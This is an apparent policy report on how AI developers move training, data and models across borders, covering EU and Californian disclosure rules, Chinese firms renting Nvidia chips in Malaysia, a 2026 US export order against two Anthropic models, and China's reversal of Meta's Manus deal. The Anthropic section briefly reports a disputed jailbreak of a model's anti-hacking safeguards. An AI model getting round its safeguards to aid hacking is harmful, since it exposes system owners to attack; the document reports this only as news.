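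The Act also gives a copyright owner less than a successful lawsuit would. Any fine goes to the authorities, and the Act awards the owner no money. The European Commission's template for the public summary asks large developers to list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. A photographer might learn that a developer had scraped a particular agency's website, but not whether it had used a particular photograph. Publishing the summary does not protect the developer from a copyright claim. Bristows notes that the Munich court treated the Act's transparency duties as helping copyright owners enforce their rights, not as replacing those rights.

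### California and Britain

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose information about their training data but sets no standard for copying. It covers generative AI systems that are available to Californians and were released or substantially changed after the start of 2022. Developers must publish a general description of the training data, including its sources or owners, whether it contains copyright material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed it. These requirements are the same wherever the system was trained.

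The law has no penalty of its own, and developers can describe billions of works in very general terms. Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets. Giving up its Californian customers would presumably have cost xAI far more than the lawsuit.

Britain has considered a European approach without adopting it. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted for an amendment by the film director Beeban Kidron to make AI companies with links to Britain follow British copyright law wherever they trained their models. The government had it removed in the Commons. Ministers had already said in a consultation that they wanted models trained in Britain and models trained abroad for the British market to compete on equal terms. But they preferred to achieve this by relaxing British law to allow commercial training unless the copyright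 owner opted out.

Musicians, authors and newspapers strongly opposed this. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to report on the subject, including systems developed abroad. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would gather more evidence. In late 2026, British law apparently still had no equivalent of recital 106.

In 1984 Britain passed a data protection law because it feared losing business to countries with stricter rules. With AI, ministers have been more worried that strict copyright rules will drive business away. A rule like Kidron's would remove the copyright advantage of training abroad for anyone who sells in Britain, but some developers might withhold their models from British customers in response. The EU can take that risk more easily because its market is several times larger.

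## Chinese developers and rented chips in Malaysia

A shortage of chips has led developers to train abroad, but there is little sign that copyright law has. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. Chinese companies have responded partly by training models in countries where they can rent those chips. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a case in which engineers carried the training data abroad in their luggage.

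### Sixty hard drives

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers to train a model, and later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

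The 80 TB is the total across all the drives, or about 1.3 TB each. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* reported 80 TB on each drive, or 4,800 TB in all, but no hard drive on sale at the time could hold 80 TB.

The company used planes because it expected an internet transfer to take months. A connection of 10 gigabits a second would carry 80 TB in about 18 hours, so the company evidently had a much slower one between China and Malaysia. At 100 megabits a second, the transfer would take 74 days, but the results could still have been sent back to China within a day. In practice, a training corpus can therefore be much harder to move than the weights made from it.

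### Why renting could be lawful

Under American export controls, a supplier needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, or to provide them to a Chinese-headquartered company in another country. But the developer in this case received no chips and instead paid to use servers that stayed in Malaysia and belonged to someone else. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* (2026) notes that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one.

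It made little difference whether the customer used the servers over the internet or sent engineers to the building. The training data came from China, so the United States had no obvious claim over it. The United States also didn't restrict taking the finished weights to China, since it had never enforced the Biden administration's controls on weights.

It is harder to say whether this rental was lawful. Huang and Lin point out that several intermediaries usually stand between Nvidia and a Chinese user, so it is difficult to tell whether anyone has broken a rule. In May 2025 the US government warned American companies to take steps to prevent customers from using their chips to train Chinese models. A data centre operator in Singapore called such training "all legally compliant", according to OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, but operators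 profit from the business. When the Commerce Department restricted renting in November 2026, it made claims about the legality of earlier arrangements that are contestable, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, said remote access by Chinese companies had been a consistent concern for officials. The January 2025 rule would have capped chip purchases by some countries and made foreign buyers accept security conditions, which Kendler said could have included a bar on Chinese users.

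The department was stricter about buying, and confirmed on 31 May 2026 that suppliers need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a dispute over whether a loophole had ever existed, and lawyers quoted by Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, saw the guidance as mostly a clarification. The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips owned by Malaysian or Singaporean companies.

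### How common is training abroad?

By late 2025 some of China's largest technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, were training their latest language models in South-East Asia, according to a Financial Times investigation carried by the Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The practice had grown steadily since April, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made only for China. The companies leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran, according to DZRH's *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips*, a Reuters summary of the investigation. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge.

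The practice continued in 2026. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips overseas, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the gap. In November, Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before the rules tightened, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. One large Chinese cloud company had discussed whether to secure more capacity overseas, and smaller developers were considering South-East Asia. The Reuters report also relies on unnamed sources, as *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out.

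Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much training Chinese companies do abroad. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in the whole of 2024, but data centres in the region serve Western customers too. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former manager of a Malaysian project says that operators may have signed large electricity contracts with half the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the suitcases were part of a substantial trade.

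### How Malaysia and the United States responded

| Measure | What it controls | Would it have stopped the training in Malaysia? |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls, since 2022 | Supplying advanced chips to China and to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere | Probably not, because the company only rented the servers |
| Malaysian permit, July 2025 | Sending American AI chips out of Malaysia or through it | No, because the chips stayed in the data centre |
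| American rule, November 2026 | Chips in data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power | Possibly, depending on the type of chip and whether the operator obtained a licence |
| Remote Access Security Act, not yet law | Foreign companies' remote use of controlled chips | It would depend on the rules the Commerce Department wrote |

Malaysia first said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). On 14 July 2025, a month after the Journal's article, the trade ministry introduced its permit with immediate effect. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) explains that the ministry used a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods not on the official list of strategic items. Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that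 such goods could be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

The permit's legal purpose is to control chips that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). But Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* connects it with concern that traders were using Malaysia to get round American controls. The permit also followed reports that the United States planned to block shipments through Malaysia and Thailand, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). It may have made smuggling harder, but a Malaysian operator could keep renting servers to Chinese customers.

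The United States restricted chip rentals sixteen months later. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, and took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries "direct or indirect access" to a significant amount of computing power. This wording would presumably cover engineers who bring their data to the data centre. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users.

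The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, a common arrangement, together they had about three times the threshold. With eight of the older A100 chips in each, they would have been just under it.

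The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face export restrictions.

Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, subject to monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require more licences or lower their status in the export control system.

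On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, along with six related entities. Three of the six were listed under Malaysia. On the Malaysian trade ministry's instructions, data centre operators were told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. Unlike the permit, this restriction covered services inside the country, but it applied only to customers that the United States had named.

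The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote use of chips. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it was apparently still before Congress in mid-November, when Chinese companies feared that it was gaining momentum, according to Bot Mutiny. The November rule does much the same by attaching conditions to the chips. An act of Congress would give the controls a firmer legal basis, and a later administration could not repeal it alone. A more modest bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

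### Did Malaysia follow Britain's course?

Like Britain in the early 1980s, Malaysia had a valuable trade to protect and stricter partners who suspected it of being a loophole. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit, according to Mustaffa. The trade ministry said Malaysia would not let anyone use it as "a channel to circumvent export controls". The timing of both its measures suggests that American pressure was important, although the ministry did not say, as Whitelaw had in the Commons, that the threat of sanctions would have forced it to act anyway.

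Britain could satisfy Sweden without losing much business, because few foreign companies seem to have used it as a data haven. Malaysia, by contrast, has paying customers in both the United States and China. American companies were its largest foreign investors across all industries in those nine months, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each. Requiring a permit for chip exports was a convenient compromise, since it addressed the complaint about smuggling without restricting the rental business.

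The compromise did not satisfy the United States for long. Sixteen months after Malaysia introduced its permit, it was on the American list of risky destinations. By contrast, Sweden stopped requiring permission to send personal data to Britain after Britain ratified Convention 108. No treaty guarantees chips to countries that meet agreed standards, and the United States can change its demands at any time. Malaysia, like Britain, used the law to keep its trade, but it relied on an existing law, did less, and got no lasting promise in return.

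The pressure on Malaysia also had visible effects much sooner. Whitelaw knew of two Swedish refusals in six years. Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia within about a week of the American rule taking effect, while it worked out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). A property consultant in Malaysia told Mustaffa that money had not left but that projects dependent on Chinese customers might struggle to find funding. The former project manager thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-East Asia might never be built.

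### Control over machines

The company carried its files to Malaysia because it could rent chips there that it could not buy in China. Nothing suggests that it wanted to escape a law about its data. It was free to keep the data in China, and it took the results back there. The case resembles the data haven that people feared in 1978 in that the company went to a country with more convenient rules, but the closest parallel from the 1970s is the Swedish companies that used foreign time-sharing services.

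Law still mattered, because American export controls had made the chips scarce in China, while Malaysia did not forbid renting them to Chinese customers. The company was therefore practising jurisdictional arbitrage, but this required a country with both permissive laws and advanced chips.

This lets the United States restrict a Malaysian data centre's supply of chips, a form of control that Sweden lacked. Sweden could forbid a company to send records to London, but it could not stop a London computer bureau from buying another computer. Western governments did restrict computer sales to the Soviet bloc at the time, though not to enforce privacy law. Nvidia can also impose its own conditions. In early November 2026 it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict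 limits*).

Few other governments have such control over chips, and this control is most useful before and during training. Once the engineers had taken the weights home, the United States could not get them back by cutting off the data centre in Malaysia, but it could make the next model harder to train and limit how many people the company could serve from rented machines.

### Leaks and Chinese chips

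Critics argue that chip controls are being evaded. Singapore charged three people in February 2025 with lying about the destination of Nvidia servers worth millions of dollars, and the Megaspeed investigation concerns a much larger business. A headline beside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* mentioned more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. High markups give traders a reason to take the risk. Renting is also harder to police than shipping, because counting the servers in a data centre doesn't reveal who is using them, or whether a customer is training a language model or running an exempt recommendation system.

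The controls still have some effect despite the leaks. Smuggled chips cost more, and a company that depends on them cannot plan as easily. Chinese companies' rush to rent capacity before the November rule suggests that they expected the rule to hurt them.

The other objection is that cutting off American chips encourages China to make its own. Huang and Lin report that some Chinese developers have already substituted domestic chips. DeepSeek, one of the best-known, trained in China on stockpiled Nvidia chips and was working with Huawei on domestic ones, according to *Chinese tech giants move AI training overseas to access Nvidia chips*, a post on the blog techwormom.pages.dev and so a weak source. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reported that Chinese investment in microchips rose sharply in the first seven months of 2026. But it thought that growth in this and related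 fields probably reflected large online retailers building data centres, and did not attribute it to export controls, so China might well have invested heavily without them.

Nvidia makes a version of this argument when it says that the world's cloud services should run on American infrastructure rather than foreign competitors'. Tighter controls would reduce its sales, so it has an interest in making the argument. Still, American power over Malaysian data centres depends on the lack of a good alternative to American chips. If the data centres could buy Chinese chips good enough for training, they could serve Chinese developers without an American licence for the machines, although the United States could still threaten Malaysia's other trade.

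## The American order against Anthropic in June 2026

Chip controls don't restrict model weights that already exist, and the United States has twice tried to control the models themselves. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. Then in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to keep two of them from all foreigners. Anthropic's foreign customers had sent the models questions over the internet and received answers, but had never held a copy of the weights.

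### The control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted chips and was the first American rule to list model weights for export control. It covered unpublished weights of models whose training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations (single calculations). Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about three months to perform that many. The bureau chose this threshold because copies of less capable models already existed worldwide, so controlling them would have achieved little.

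Exporters needed a licence for every destination, but the rule made an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could receive the weights in those places and in most other countries if they took specified security measures. The exception did not cover sites in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau would normally refuse a licence to anyone else. It reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once might keep the model's full abilities permanently.

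The controls exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best published one, because nobody has a reason to steal a model if they can download a better one. The controls would therefore have covered fewer closed models as published ones improved. A developer could also have exempted any model by publishing its weights, but it would have given away its main asset.

The rule also covered weights made abroad. If a foreign company trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to American export law, the weights became subject to that law too. A Malaysian developer that trained such a model at home on Nvidia's advanced chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to India. Training the model further on other chips would not have removed this requirement.

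However, the rule added no restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. It also exempted the foreign employees of American and allied companies. A customer in India could have used the model, and an Indian engineer in California could have worked on the weights without a licence. The June 2026 letter restricted both kinds of access.

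### What the Commerce Department withdrew

The department's own statements show that two accounts of how the rule ended are not quite right. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that the bureau rescinded it in May 2025.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the department announced that it was rescinding it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said that the bureau still planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and would later issue a replacement rule. The head of the bureau had told officials not to enforce the existing rule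 in the meantime.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later asked the department what it had done. The department answered in January 2026 that it had only begun rescinding the rule, which would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from May, accepted this. But it found that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, so the department had to submit that policy to Congress before it could take effect.

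In February 2026 the bureau sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported in the summer that the Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations and that the bureau planned to rescind it formally by the end of September.

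In June 2026, the United States still had a written control on model weights but had told companies it would not enforce it. Enforcing the control would not have achieved what the department wanted that month, because it allowed exports to allies and did not restrict customers who used a model through an API.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 is particularly good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic intended it for governments and selected companies. Fable 5 is a public version with safeguards that block hacking tasks. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

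The letter used what export lawyers call the "is informed" power. Exporters normally learn from published rules what needs a licence, but this power lets the bureau privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the bureau has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

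This letter was much broader. Anthropic needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. A foreign person here means anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated outside the US. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

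The order also expressly covered deemed exports and deemed re-exports. A deemed re-export is the release, outside the United States, of controlled technology to someone from a third country. If an American company's London office gives a Brazilian engineer controlled technology, the law treats this as sending it from Britain to Brazil. Because the order covered deemed exports, it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Rozenshtein pointed out that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

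Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all users. The company could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans, at least at short notice, so Americans lost access too, although the letter had not required this. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

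The letter did not explain why the controls were necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

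Anthropic replied that the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged the government to lift the restrictions. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it. Most of what is known about the government's reasons is second-hand, and much of it comes from people with an interest in the outcome.

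On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5, even though it was the weaker model. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July.

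### Is answering a prompt an export?

When a customer in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only the text of the answer reaches France. Rozenshtein suggests that the government might have been trying to control the weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the model.

The government's legal case is strongest for the weights, because they are the technology itself. Even the Harvard essay, which is sceptical of the order, accepts that giving a foreign employee access to the weights is probably a release of technology. But a control on weights alone would not have affected customers, who never receive them.

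The case for controlling answers depends on the legal definition of technology, which includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Mythos 5 wrote a working cyberattack for a foreign user, the answer might be controlled technology, and it would have been sent abroad. That might justify blocking the answer, but it is harder to see how it could justify refusing to give a Canadian a recipe. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and that argument depends on the disputed jailbreak. The letter also restricted the models as a whole, without mentioning individual answers or the controlled items they might help someone make.

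To cover every customer, the department had to treat access itself as an export. Its critics have several arguments against this:

- In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that merely having potential access to technology does not amount to a release, because the technology has not been revealed.
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
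- The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that members thought the department lacked power over remote use.

The government's best reply is probably that access to a model allows distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this to its models. A foreign company could obtain much of what the weights can do this way without ever receiving them. But the export regulations already address a similar risk in ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is not a deemed export. The Harvard essay argues that if that risk doesn't make object code a controlled release, the possibility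 of distillation shouldn't make access to a model one either.

The other objection concerns the letter's reach. The letter cited a power to license exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown thought reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about such services, but it found no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreigner. The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked on 18 June whether the department had followed the consultation process that goes with this power.

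The critics seem to have the better legal argument where ordinary customers are concerned. The bureau had said for years that using software remotely was not an export, and the letter as published did not explain why AI models should be treated differently. The bureau's November rule on rented chips avoided this problem because it did not depend on classifying the rental of computing time as an export.

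### The lawsuit and the approvals that followed

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in a federal court in Washington. The company had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the export control statute and interfered with its contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

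Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on whether access is an export, and the department could use the same theory again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said that until policymakers set clear rules, every company building on American AI faces the same threat of disruption.

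It may not need to, because developers now show the government their models before releasing them. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to submit models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. In his letter of the same day, Lutnick said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Even after the controls ended, Anthropic was coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could use Mythos 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

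The June executive order says it creates no licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. A company that saw Anthropic lose its two best models within hours has a strong reason to volunteer for testing.

Nobody outside the government knows exactly what would lead it to restrict another model. Hoefer describes two possible standards. Under the first, the government would restrict a model only if it added substantially to what an adversary could already do with other tools. Under the second, it would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if rival models had the same one. The first standard would affect few models and supports Anthropic's complaint about the June order. The second could cover nearly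 every frontier model, but Hoefer thinks critics dismiss it too easily, because a government that waits for proof may act too late to stop a dangerous ability from spreading. The second standard is also easier to apply, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do.

### Allies and adversaries

Sweden decided whether to let personal data go abroad partly by how well the receiving country would protect it, so Britain could remove the barrier by changing its law and joining Convention 108. No change in British or Canadian law would have helped in June 2026, because the letter treated all foreigners alike.

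The AI Diffusion Rule was closer to the Swedish approach. It favoured allies that had measures to stop sensitive technology from being diverted, and it imposed security conditions on companies that received weights. An ally could see what it had to do to stay on the list. The June letter contained no list of allies, and the first easing of the controls named only American institutions.

The European Union had obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. Several allies were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical computer systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week before the letter, the Trump administration had told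 its national security agencies to make sure that no company could cut off an AI system they relied on.

European politicians in 2026 had no equivalent of Britain's data protection law to pass, so they talked about depending less on American technology. Governments also made some progress towards common rules at the G7 summit in June, where they discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models, though countries outside the scheme would presumably be no better off.

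The order was also far more disruptive than Sweden's two known refusals to let data be sent to Britain. Anthropic said it had to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Swedish permits covered only data that left the country. The department read the American order as also applying when a foreigner used weights that stayed in the United States. Moving a file to a data haven does not change the nationality of the people using it, so doing so offers little protection against an order like this.

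### Copies already held abroad

A developer may not escape export controls by moving a copy of its weights abroad before they begin. The letter to Anthropic covered re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single foreign country. If Anthropic had already had a copy of Mythos 5 in a rented data centre in Dublin when the letter arrived, the letter would still have restricted what Anthropic could do with that copy.

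| What Anthropic does with the Dublin copy | How export law classifies it | Licence needed under the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unused, or deletes it | Not an export | No |
| Brings it back to California | Not a re-export, because the destination is the United States | No |
| Sends it to a data centre in Frankfurt | Re-export | Yes |
| Gives it to another company in Ireland | Transfer within a country | Yes |
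| Lets a Polish engineer in Dublin work on the weights | Deemed re-export | Yes |
| Uses it to answer a customer in Paris | Re-export, if access counts as an export | Disputed |

The published wording did not order Anthropic to return any copies to the United States. But a copy that the company could neither move to another foreign country nor use to serve foreign customers would have had little commercial value. Anthropic would have been no better off than if it had kept all its copies in California.

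The United States has punished companies in other industries for breaking its re-export rules. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, moved assembly and testing of some partly American-made products to South Korea to avoid losing business after the government restricted one of its customers. In February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, over unlicensed re-exports. That June the bureau fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two German subsidiaries had made sensors and software with American-designed equipment and supplied them for Huawei without American licences. Miller & Chevalier, the law firm that describes both cases, notes that Bosch had reported itself.

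These companies paid because they had too much business at stake to defy the United States. An AI developer that sells to Americans or depends on Nvidia chips would also find it hard to ignore a re-export rule. An American developer would find it even harder, because its managers could face prosecution at home. Whether such a developer could move its whole business abroad is a separate question.

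The threat is weaker against a foreign company that already holds the weights and needs nothing more from the United States. American law might still prohibit the company from passing them on, but the bureau would have to detect the transfer and have some way to punish the company. Both are harder with a copied file than with chipmaking machines, which leave customs records when shipped and need spare parts.

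## Manus, the American laboratories and whether a developer can move

In the summer of 2025 the Chinese start-up that makes Manus moved its head office, founders and best engineers to Singapore. Manus is an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step jobs such as market research with little human help. The following spring Chinese officials questioned two of the founders in Beijing and stopped them from leaving the country. The government then ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the company. No leading American developer is known to have tried to leave the United States, and there are good reasons to think that one would fail.

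### What Manus moved

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the parent company of Manus, in 2022. Its Chinese engineers built Manus, which quickly became popular in March 2025. A month later, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led an investment that valued the company at nearly $500 million, according to Zhang (2026), who studies Australia's relations with China at the University of Technology Sydney.

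Manus's move to Singapore was probably an attempt to escape American restrictions on Chinese companies, more than any Chinese law. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, notes that American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and that the US Treasury was reportedly examining Benchmark's stake in Manus. A Singaporean company might also find it easier to get Nvidia chips.

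The founders moved in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*. By mid-2025 the company had replaced its Beijing-centred structure with a holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore. Zhang says that 40 of the 120 employees, all core engineers, moved and that the company laid off the rest.

Manus's most valuable property was probably the algorithms, system architecture and methods for coordinating several models identified in *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), rather than a set of weights. Engineers could carry most of this across a border on a laptop or in their heads.

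In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Chan, Leung and Chan (2026) report in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* that Meta promised Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its operations in China.

### How China reversed the sale

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it was assessing the purchase, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both travelled from Singapore, where they were by then based. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign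 investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. The foreign ministry said it had no information about the reported exit ban, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

On 27 April the commission published a one-line order that prohibited the purchase and required everyone involved to withdraw. It gave no reasons. By then Manus's investors had reportedly received their money and its employees had joined Meta's AI team. Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law.

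The commission acted under the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. Zhou explains that foreign investors must notify the government before they take control of a business in sensitive fields, including key technologies. An investor can have control without a majority of the shares if it has enough influence over the company's decisions, staff or technology. A full review can take 105 working days or longer. Officials may then approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and they can order the parties to restore the situation that existed before the investment. Zhou thinks this was probably the first publicly reported use of the measures to prohibit a foreign purchase in AI.

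It is unclear whether the measures applied, because they cover investment within China and Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* suggests that Beijing could argue either that the original parent company still had some presence in China or that the technology should never have left. The second argument would reach much further, because almost any start-up that began in China would remain subject to Chinese control wherever it went. Zhou expects Chinese regulators to consider not just where a company is registered but where it developed its technology, whose data it used, and how closely its staff are still tied to China. Zhou is inferring this too, since the commission didn't explain its decision.

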